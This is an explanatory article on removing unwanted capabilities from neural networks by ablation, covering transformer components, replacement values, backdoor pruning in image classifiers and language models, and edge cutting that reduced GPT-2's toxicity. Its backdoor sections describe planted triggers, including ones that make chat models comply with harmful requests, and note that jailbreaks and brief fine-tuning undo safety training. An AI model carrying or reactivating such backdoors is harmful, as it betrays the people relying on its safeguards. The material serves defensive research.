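# Removing unwanted capabilities from neural networks by ablation, and why it often fails

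## What ablation is and what counts as removing a capability

In machine learning, ablation means disabling part of a neural network and measuring how the rest performs. The word comes from surgery, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Since then, engineers have mostly used ablation to measure how much each part of a system contributes, which they judge by how far performance falls without it.

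Some safety researchers hope to use ablation to remove unwanted capabilities from language models. A model trained on much of the internet picks up things its developers would rather it lacked, such as the ability to write abuse or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. Removing these by ablation relies on two doubtful assumptions, that each capability sits in a particular part of the network and that deleting that part removes the capability.

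### Why delete an ability at all

Developers mostly deal with unwanted abilities by training the model to refuse, which changes its default behaviour but leaves most of the ability in place. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. In 2023 several research groups also undid the safety training of leading models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on new examples, and in one case ten examples were enough. A jailbreak doesn't work on a model that lacks the ability, and ten examples are too few to teach it a subject like virology.

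*Scoping* a model means leaving it with the abilities its job requires and as little else as possible. Developers can do this in two ways. Data filtering leaves the unwanted material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Post-hoc unlearning changes a model that has already learned the material, usually by fine-tuning, and ablation is the most literal form of unlearning. Scoping also offers some protection against misuses that developers never imagined, because a model without the relevant knowledge will fail at them.

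Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider unlearning most viable for privacy, where the job is to remove identifiable pieces of data, and much less viable for controlling capabilities. Knowledge of software vulnerabilities helps defenders as well as attackers, and a model that has lost it may fail to notice the same vulnerabilities in code it writes itself. A model may also rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge it has kept. They argue that a capability is spread more widely through the parameters than a single fact, which may have a location in the network, because a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge interacting.

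The target of removal may be a fact, a skill or a tendency. A fact is a piece of information, such as the ingredients of a nerve agent. A skill is a proficiency, such as writing Python. A tendency is something the model does by default, such as flattering its user. The line between facts and skills is blurry. A comment under the LessWrong post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* points out that writing Python requires knowing its syntax, so removing enough facts might remove the skill.

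The distinction between tendencies and the other two matters more. A capability is whatever a model can do under some reasonable prompt or after slight retraining, and a tendency can disappear while the matching capability stays. A model that never insults anyone unprompted may still write very good insults on request. Removing only the tendency is good enough for a customer-service bot, but not when the goal is to remove weapons knowledge.

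### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes up through the layers of the network. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any height the stream is a plain sum:

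stream = original token vector + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

Attention heads move information between tokens. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can carry what the network has computed about the Colosseum to the last word, where the network has to predict "Rome". Each attention layer contains several heads, which work independently and in parallel. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream.

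The additive design makes ablation easy to carry out, since removing a head only removes one term from a sum and the network still runs. It also makes the effects hard to predict, because whatever a head adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so any later layer may be using it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After 25 layers, about a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions, so they must share dimensions.

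### Ablating units and cutting edges

A *unit* is any part that one can disable whole: a neuron, a head, a layer. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact formula for the case of heads. The output of an attention layer is

a = ξ₁h₁W₁ + ξ₂h₂W₂ + … + ξₙhₙWₙ

where hᵢ is what head i computes, Wᵢ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and ξᵢ is a switch that normally stands at 1. Ablating head i means setting ξᵢ to 0. No learned weight changes, so the experimenter can switch the head back on afterwards.

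*Pruning* makes ablation permanent by setting the weights themselves to zero. Engineers usually prune to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, so they look for the weights that matter least. Removing an ability instead requires finding the weights that matter most to it and, ideally, affect nothing else.

An *edge* is the path by which one unit's output reaches another unit. Ablating a head changes the stream for every later layer, whereas ablating an edge changes only what one recipient gets from that head. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that edge ablation is more specific, since it disturbs fewer causal pathways and risks fewer side effects. It is also harder to implement and takes more computation.

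### What to put in the gap

Later layers take a disabled unit's output as input, so the experimenter has to replace that output with some value. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the unit's average output over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses the unit's output on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the use of resample ablation with an example. The experimenter saves a unit's activation while the model runs on "The Louvre is in", then pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location. Only the landmark differs, so any change in the answer comes from the information about the landmark.

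These options delete different things. Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, including any constant amount it adds regardless of the input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that a mean-ablated head keeps adding that constant and loses only the part that depends on the input. Miller and colleagues point out more generally that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what those inputs have in common. For example, if every prompt is in English, the signal that the text is English survives.

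A worse problem is that the replacement value can itself do harm. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two effects. The first, *deletion*, is the loss of the information the unit held about the input. The second, *spoofing*, comes from the new value. It may match what the unit would output for a very different input, so that later layers process the wrong input. Or it may conflict with the other units' outputs, producing a combination that never occurred in training, and later activations can then turn into noise.

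To tell the two apart, Li and Janson searched for the constant that caused the least loss when it replaced each unit's output. A constant carries no information about the input, so if another method that also removes this information causes more loss, the extra loss must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. So nearly nine tenths of the loss from zeroing a typical unit came from spoofing rather than missing information.

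Researchers don't agree on which replacement value is best. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because it inserts only values that the network really produces, while zero usually lies outside the range that occurred in training. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that resampling did by far the most damage in the language model Mistral 7B. They ablated a random half of its attention neurons, the individual numbers inside the heads' outputs. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to between 48% and 51% with zeros, means or each neuron's most common value, and to between 18% and 27% with resampling.

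The two conclusions are easier to reconcile given where the values came from. Pochinkov's group took theirs from random characters, random tokens and machine-written text, all unrelated to the passage the model was reading, whereas swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum is much less disruptive.

The choice between zeros and means sometimes hardly matters. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means. General ability dropped by about 1 either way. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6. A random control like this is useful in any ablation experiment, because without it a low score could mean either that the model has lost an ability or that its later layers are receiving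 meaningless input.

### A network with two units

A toy network small enough to check by hand shows most of what can go wrong. It has two units, h1 and h2, and receives two types of input. On type A inputs, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. On type B inputs, h1 = 0 and h2 = −1. Its skill A succeeds on type A inputs when h1 + h2 is above 0, and its skill B succeeds on type B inputs when h2 is below 0. Three edges lead to the outputs, one from each unit to skill A and one from h2 to skill B. Suppose somebody wants to remove skill A and keep skill B.

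| What the experimenter does | h1 + h2 at output A, on type A | h2 at output B, on type B | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 | works | works |
| Zeroes h1 | 1 | −1 | works | works |
| Zeroes h2 | 1 | 0 | works | fails |
| Zeroes both units | 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| Cuts both edges into output A | 0 | −1 | fails | works |

Zeroing h1 removes neither skill, zeroing h2 removes only skill B, and zeroing both units removes both skills. Only cutting the two edges into output A removes skill A and keeps skill B.

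Skill A survives the loss of either unit because each unit alone is enough to support it, which is called *redundancy*. An experimenter who tests the units one at a time will see no loss of skill A and may wrongly conclude that neither unit matters. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate, which stays on as long as one of its inputs is on. Real transformers also have redundancy, including backup heads that become active only when another head fails, a form of self-repair.

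Ablating h2 also damages skill B because h2 is *polysemantic*, meaning it takes part in two or more unrelated functions. Neurons in language models are often polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may be active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

The toy network also shows spoofing. Zeroing h2 leaves skill A intact because h1 still supplies a 1. Resampling h2 from a type B input instead sets it to −1, so the sum becomes 1 + (−1) = 0 and skill A fails. Both operations delete the same information, but the resampled −1 is also a false signal that the input is type B.

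Mean ablation has the opposite problem. If half the inputs are of each type, the averages are 0.5 for h1 and 0 for h2. Replacing each unit's value with its average makes the sum 0.5 on every input. Skill A then looks fully intact if it is tested only on type A inputs, although neither unit holds any information about the input.

*Superposition* is one explanation of why polysemantic units are so common. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair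 pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The drawback is interference, since a feature that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. Rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere little. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many *almost* perpendicular directions. Their number grows exponentially with the dimension n, while at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

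The network with h1 and h2 is polysemantic but not, strictly speaking, in superposition, because it has two units for its two types of input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, and treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Superposition is a concern for removal because rare features are natural candidates for it, and knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is presumably rare in the training data. That knowledge may well share its neurons with many harmless things.

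Real networks show the pattern of the toy example, at least for large units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models and identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most to each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They then zeroed those units. Ablating a task's own units hurt it only slightly more than ablating another task's units did. The gap was 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring importance and 5.4 under another. The tasks mostly shared the same MLP layers.

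Single neurons were far more specific than larger units, and removing a task's own neurons hurt it much more than removing another task's. But the important neurons varied from example to example. Neurons that were important in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in any one example. Large units are therefore involved in too many tasks to delete safely, and a list of individual neurons may miss most of what the model uses.

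### Three tests of removal

A claim to have removed a capability must pass three tests. Two of them need data: a *forget set*, which represents the ability being removed, and a *retain set*, which represents the abilities the network should keep.

1. Performance on the forget set should drop, ideally to the level of guessing.
2. Performance on the retain set should not. Any loss there is collateral damage.
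3. The ability should stay gone when somebody asks in a new way or retrains the model a little.

Barez and colleagues list much the same requirements, which they call generalizability, locality and robustness to relearning. They add resistance to attacks and reasonable use of compute.

*Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (Kum, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why a drop in the target capability means little unless other capabilities are measured too. The researchers scored every parameter of Llama-3.1-8B by its importance for code, then set to zero those that were in the top 0.5% for code but not in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia text. The share of programming problems the model solved on the HumanEval benchmark fell from 62.8% to zero. Zeroing the same number of other parameters of similar magnitude left it at 59.8%, so the drop was not just the result of random damage. But the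 score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell, from 81.5% to 18.0%, and common-sense reasoning lost about ten points. Kum and colleagues call the region biased towards code rather than exclusive to it, which seems to understate the damage to mathematics.

The third test separates removal from concealment. Barez's group write that unlearning by fine-tuning typically masks a capability and leaves the underlying mechanism largely intact, so the capability can return after a small amount of further training, sometimes on unrelated data. Cutting edges can have the same weakness. In the toy network, the operation that passed the first two tests fails this one, because h2 is still positive for type A and negative for type B. Restoring a single weight, from h2 to output A, brings the whole skill back. Zeroing h2 doesn't safely remove skill B either, because the other unit, h1, still differs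 between the types, and retraining could build a new edge from h1 to output B with a shifted threshold.

An ability that returns with retraining is weak evidence that ablation failed to remove it, because with enough data and time a network can learn almost anything, including things it never knew. The test is whether the ability returns faster than a comparable model, usually one trained on filtered data, learns it from scratch. Retraining also affects ablation results outside safety research. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that in some sequence-labelling networks, the apparent importance of a component differed by about a factor of ten between simply removing it and retraining the network without it.

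### The claim that ablation needs interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Many people who hope to remove capabilities by ablation assume they must first use interpretability to find the mechanism behind a capability, then remove only that mechanism. The toy network seems to support this assumption. Deleting units blindly either did nothing or broke skill B, and the right cut is obvious to anyone who knows which units feed into which.

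Yet a program could find that cut without anyone understanding the toy network. The network has three edges, so there are eight combinations, and the program could try them all and keep the one that scores best on the forget and retain sets. Exhaustive search is infeasible in a real model because every additional edge doubles the number of combinations. But gradients, which also drive training, give a rough estimate of every part's importance in a few passes. Kum's group chose their parameters this way, with no account of what any of them does.

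The claim could mean that successful removal requires an explanation of how the network produces the ability, or only that it requires *localisation*, a reliable map of which parts carry the ability. Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet. When Li and Subramani ran their two scoring methods on the same task in the same model, the resulting sets of heads and MLP layers overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. Sets that one of those methods picked for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. If a developer relied on such a map, the parts they removed would depend more on the choice of method than on the ability. One way around this difficulty is to decide during training where an ability will form, so that the developer doesn't have to search for it.

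## Pruning hidden triggers out of image classifiers

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Several research groups began studying such attacks in 2017, when paying another company to train a network was already common. A dishonest company could return a network that did well on the customer's test data but failed whenever the company wanted it to.

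If ablation can remove anything cleanly, it should be able to remove a backdoor, a small behaviour somebody added on top of everything else the network does.

### Fine-Pruning step by step

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reproduced three backdoors from earlier research and tried to remove them. A face recognition network covering 1,283 people identified anyone in a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. A network for spoken digits reported the next digit up whenever the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic sign detector misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it. All three were convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, although the digit network processed sound.

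The defender in this scenario has the network and some clean inputs, but doesn't know the trigger and has no examples of it. That amounts to a retain set without a forget set, so the defender can't compare how neurons respond to the two. Liu and colleagues looked instead for neurons that clean inputs hardly use:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
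2. Prune the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring accuracy on clean inputs each time.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, here 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

At first the pruning changes nothing, because the least active neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the backdoor stops working, and clean accuracy begins to fall only later. The backdoors failed once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, so most of the layer was spare capacity. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor fails, and has to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops.

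The table shows the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works) and the accuracy on clean inputs before and after the full procedure.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% | 84.9% → 87.3% |

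The procedure lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and the traffic sign network's accuracy improved. The 29% attack success rate that remained on that network overstates the backdoor's remaining effect. The attacker only wanted the network to be wrong, so the score counts every error on a sign with a note, including errors unrelated to the backdoor.

Fine-tuning alone was enough to disable the backdoor in the face network but hardly affected the one in the traffic sign network. Training changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron influences the loss on the training examples. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input doesn't influence that loss, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves its weights as the attacker set them.

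### Why a backdoor suits ablation

A backdoor that gives everybody in certain sunglasses the same name requires very little computation. The attacker teaches it separately, through extra training examples that contain the trigger, and the network's normal job doesn't depend on it. Since the network has spare capacity, training can put the backdoor in neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. In the toy network with two units, this would be like a third unit that outputs 0 on both types of input. Anyone could find that unit without knowing what it was for, and delete it without harming either skill.

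Most unwanted abilities are harder to isolate than a hidden trigger. A language model learns virology from the same kind of text, and with the same training objective, as the rest of biology. A search for neurons that are idle on ordinary text would miss any polysemantic neurons that hold this knowledge, because they also respond to other topics.

### Why pruning alone was not enough

Pruning without fine-tuning left the digit backdoor working 13% of the time and the traffic sign backdoor 35% of the time, and it used up the 4% loss of clean accuracy that the stopping rule allows. Pruning also depends on the backdoor being in idle neurons, but Liu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can share neurons with normal function. In that case, pruning the least active neurons first fails badly. When they pruned a face network with such a backdoor, clean accuracy dropped below 23% before the backdoor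 stopped working. On the digit network, reducing attack success to 13% cut clean accuracy by 55%.

Fine-tuning helps most when a backdoor shares neurons with normal function. Those neurons are active on clean inputs, so training on clean data changes their weights. Fine-Pruning reduced attack success to zero on faces and digits and to 37% on traffic signs. Pruning still helped, since fine-tuning alone left the digit backdoor working 52% of the time. But when neurons are shared, retraining has to remove much of the behaviour that ablation was meant to remove.

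A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that networks can keep remnants of a backdoor after a seemingly successful defence, and that an attacker may be able to use them to reactivate it. Liu and colleagues did not test for this.

### Pruning the neurons that are easiest to disturb

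Inactivity on clean data is only a rough sign that a neuron belongs to a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a better sign by multiplying each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1 and searching for the combination that caused the most errors on clean images. Networks with a backdoor made more errors than a clean network under changes of the same size, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's chosen answer, although no image contained the trigger.

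Wu and Wang explain this by the backdoor neuron's output on clean images, which is close to zero. Slightly larger weights or a slightly larger bias can raise that output enough to produce the planted behaviour without a trigger. They therefore measure sensitivity as how much the network's errors on clean images can grow under small, deliberately harmful changes to its neurons.

To turn this into a pruning rule, they gave every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and chose the masks that minimise

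α · (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) · (loss on clean images under the worst changes to the neurons)

With α = 0.2, most of the weight falls on the second term. They allowed changes of up to 40%, then pruned every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2 and did no fine-tuning afterwards.

They tested the method on six attacks against ResNet-18, a common image network, trained to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The defender had only 500 clean images. Attack success fell from an average of 98% to about 1%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With the same 500 images, Fine-Pruning left attack success at 21% on average and 65% for one of the attacks, and it lowered accuracy by 2 points. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate reduced attack success to 3%, almost as low as the new method did, but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points.

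The better ranking also meant far fewer deletions. Against the attack that had resisted Fine-Pruning, Wu and Wang pruned 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons. When they searched harder for damaging changes of the same size, they pruned 296 neurons, but this did not help. The backdoor still worked 31% of the time, apparently because too many unrelated neurons now looked sensitive as well. In a much smaller network for handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.4% and kept clean accuracy at 99%, whereas deleting 150 neurons in a later layer left attack success at 4.4% and reduced accuracy to 92.5%.

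Which neurons were deleted mattered much more than how many. A score computed from clean images was enough to find the right ones, so nobody had to know what the trigger was or how the network recognised it.

### Backdoors in language models

These results only partly carry over to language models. Researchers have disabled backdoors in these models with small edits, but pruning whatever isn't needed on clean data has done poorly.

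*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, by Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), is the closest test of that rule. Despite the title, they worked with BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a rare sentence structure and a change of style, such as to that of the Bible. They tried six ways of choosing attention heads to prune, most of which removed the heads that seemed to matter least on clean data, and then fine-tuned the model.

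After fine-tuning alone, the sentence-structure trigger made the model label 42% of negative reviews as positive, and the style trigger did so for 35%. The best pruning method lowered these rates to 32% and 28%. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered them to 33% and 28%, so deleting heads added almost nothing.

Neuron pruning has worked much better in chat models. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Across five models, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average. Three older pruning methods reduced the success rate to about 30%, while their method reduced it to 3% by changing about 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept around 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

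Unlike the image defences, this method relies on triggered inputs. A program first searches for a string that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger. It then compares each neuron's activation on harmful requests that include the string with its activation on normal prompts, and scales down the neurons that differ most. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the original triggers, but when Li and colleagues tested the original triggers, attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did with the strings.

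They scaled the neurons down rather than zeroing them because a scaling factor very close to zero still disabled the backdoor but made the models' coding and conversation scores collapse. Although only one neuron in a thousand was selected, some of those selected must also have contributed to normal performance.

Pruning makes the model refuse again, but it presumably removes only the tendency to comply when the trigger is present and leaves the model's knowledge, and therefore its capability, in place.

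Other work helps explain why backdoors in language models are harder to isolate. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with deliberately planted, harmless backdoors. After a fixed phrase, the model continues an English text in French or German. Earlier studies of the same models, summarised in the paper, found that the trigger uses the model's existing language components rather than a separate mechanism. Disrupting the place the trigger's signal passes through can weaken the backdoor, but it can also damage normal abilities.

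Antoun and colleagues therefore looked for something smaller to delete. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features of the attention and MLP outputs perfectly distinguished triggered prompts from others, yet ablating them rarely stopped the model from switching to French. Ablating features of the residual stream reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. A defender who chose features by how reliably they respond to the trigger could easily have deleted the wrong ones.

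Attacks also vary in how many features the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 60 features that contributed most to each of several backdoors. In one family of attacks, 27 to 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when the backdoored model received its trigger, much like the idle neurons in the image networks. In another family, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 also responded to ordinary inputs. Two existing defences cut attack success to about 16% or 17% in the first family but left it at around 90% in the second. Resetting suspicious features to their values in a clean version of the model cut attack success to 15% or less in both families, but a defender won't always have a clean version.

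Another option is to delete a direction in the residual stream instead of neurons, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) do in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They assume that the defender already knows the trigger. The average activation with the trigger minus the average without it gives, after a small correction, a backdoor direction b of length 1. In its plainest form the edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the stream with

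W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

so that the edited layers can no longer write anything along b.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a version of Google's Gemma-3-4B with a backdoor that made it insult the user. The plain edit lowered attack success to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse requests, so deleting it also weakened refusal. Their full method protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor, which limited the increase to about 6 points. Across six attacks, it cut average attack success from 99% to 2% in Gemma and 5% in the similarly sized Qwen3-4B, and general capabilities fell by less than 1%.

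## Cutting twelve connections to make GPT-2 less toxic

A model learns toxic language from web text along with everything else, so this ability, unlike a planted backdoor, is unlikely to depend on idle neurons. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to remove it from GPT-2 Small by cutting edges rather than deleting units. After they cut 12 of the network's 11,611 edges, the model wrote noticeably less abuse and predicted ordinary text about as well as before. But it also predicted abusive text about as well as before, so the result did not meet their own definition of removal.

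### GPT-2 as a graph

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Li and colleagues treated every head and every MLP as a node and added a node each for the input and the output, which gives 144 + 12 + 2 = 158 nodes.

Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, each term in it can count as a separate edge from an earlier node to the later node that receives it. An MLP layer also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer. Every pair of nodes therefore has an edge, except pairs of heads in the same layer, which work in parallel. The 158 nodes form 12,403 pairs, and each of the 12 layers has 66 pairs of heads, so 12,403 − 792 = 11,611 edges remain.

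Li and colleagues cut edges rather than nodes because nodes are often polysemantic. A head might pass information about a hostile tone to one later head and information about the sentence's subject to another, and deleting it would lose both. An edge can also carry a mixture, so cutting edges reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Training the cuts

With far too many possible sets of cuts to try, Li and colleagues made the cuts adjustable, so that gradients could find good ones. Each edge gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the recipient receives

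w · (actual output) + (1 − w) · (replacement value)

An edge with w = 1 is intact and one with w = 0 is cut. All the weights start at 1, and training changes only them, leaving GPT-2's own parameters alone. Together they form a *mask*, and training looks for the mask that minimises

(loss on ordinary text) − α · (loss on toxic text) + λ · (number of edges cut)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The toxic text was comments from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that a Google classifier scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. The minus sign rewards masks that make the toxic text harder to predict, and α sets how strongly. Li and colleagues increased λ during training, so that training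 first found cuts that worked and then kept as few of them as possible.

At the end they rounded every mask weight to 0 or 1. A mask full of half-cut edges could behave quite differently after rounding. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, they discouraged half-cuts by adding a penalty of √(1 − w) for each edge of weight w. Two half-cut edges then add about 1.41 to the penalty, while one fully cut edge adds 1.

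In that experiment, the goal was to stop a network with 50 hidden neurons from recognising 3s, given only 30 examples of them. Li and colleagues made pairs of digits share an output, because otherwise the mask could simply have cut every edge leading to the output for 3. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 edges lowered accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

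The researchers trained two masks for GPT-2. One replaced the output on each cut edge with zero, used α = 0.2, and cut 12 edges. The other replaced it with the average output, used α = 0.15, and cut 84 edges.

### The results

Li and colleagues compared the masks with three ways of changing the model's weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict toxic text badly and does nothing to preserve its performance on other text. Joint fine-tuning adjusts GPT-2's weights to minimise the first two terms of the mask objective. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model to predict toxic text better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

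The toxicity scores in the table come from Detoxify, a classifier that rated the model's completions of toxic prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst prompts are those for which the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

| | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
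| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The 12 cuts lowered average toxicity by 28%, and by 40% on the worst prompts, while barely worsening the model's prediction of ordinary text. The 84 cuts lowered both scores further and improved the prediction of ordinary text, presumably because the mask had been trained on more text of the same kind.

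The 40% drop probably overstates the effect of cutting these edges. Li and colleagues chose the prompts whose completions by the original model scored as most toxic, and some of those scores were high partly by chance. Almost any change to the model would produce different completions, which would tend to score lower. Cutting 12 random edges would show how much of the drop comes from this selection, but they report no such control.

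Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output and preserved the model's performance on ordinary text, except where that text followed toxic text. In those cases, the loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402, whereas cutting the 12 connections raised it only to 4.623. The jointly fine-tuned model would therefore be a poor choice for summarising a complaint that quotes an insult. Gradient ascent ruined the model altogether.

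Task arithmetic did worse than the 12 cuts on toxicity and on ordinary text, but it raised the loss on toxic text by more. Li and colleagues' claim that the cuts beat it on every measure is therefore not quite right.

Low toxicity scores can also be misleading. Gradient ascent scored a near-perfect 0.015 only because the model wrote gibberish, which isn't offensive. Beniwal and Singh (2026) had the same problem in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* when they edited ten layers of Llama-3.2-3B too strongly. The share of toxic outputs fell from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 22 to 9,297. They also found that two classifiers could disagree about whether an edit had made a model more or less toxic. GPT-2's loss on ordinary text hardly changed after the 12 cuts, so its output had not turned into gibberish. But the evidence that it became less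 toxic rests on one classifier.

### Less toxic output, nearly the same loss

Li and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of texts on which the model's loss is below some threshold K. Removing it means raising that loss above K without raising the loss on any behaviour that doesn't overlap with it. They don't give a value of K for toxic text, but they treat a loss below 5 as low. On the toxic texts where GPT-2 started below 5, the 12 cuts raised the average loss only from 4.435 to 4.486, so by that standard they didn't remove the behaviour.

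Across all toxic text, the loss rose from 4.954 to 5.027, crossing 5 only because it started so close. This means the probability GPT-2 gave to the actual next token fell by about 7% on geometric average. With 84 edges cut, the loss fell to 4.895, so GPT-2 became slightly better at predicting toxic text while writing much less of it.

The average loss may understate the effect on abusive words, because most words in an abusive comment are ordinary. If one token in twenty is abusive and the whole increase from the 12 cuts falls on those tokens, their loss rises by about 1.46, which reduces their probability to less than a quarter of what it was. That might well explain the milder output, but the model could still produce the words.

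A modest change in probabilities can change the output a lot, because one different word changes the text that follows. For example, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO, the most likely word was "work" and the swear word was third. The training more than halved toxicity scores but barely changed the vectors in the MLP layers that promote toxic words. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors, and they conclude that DPO had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

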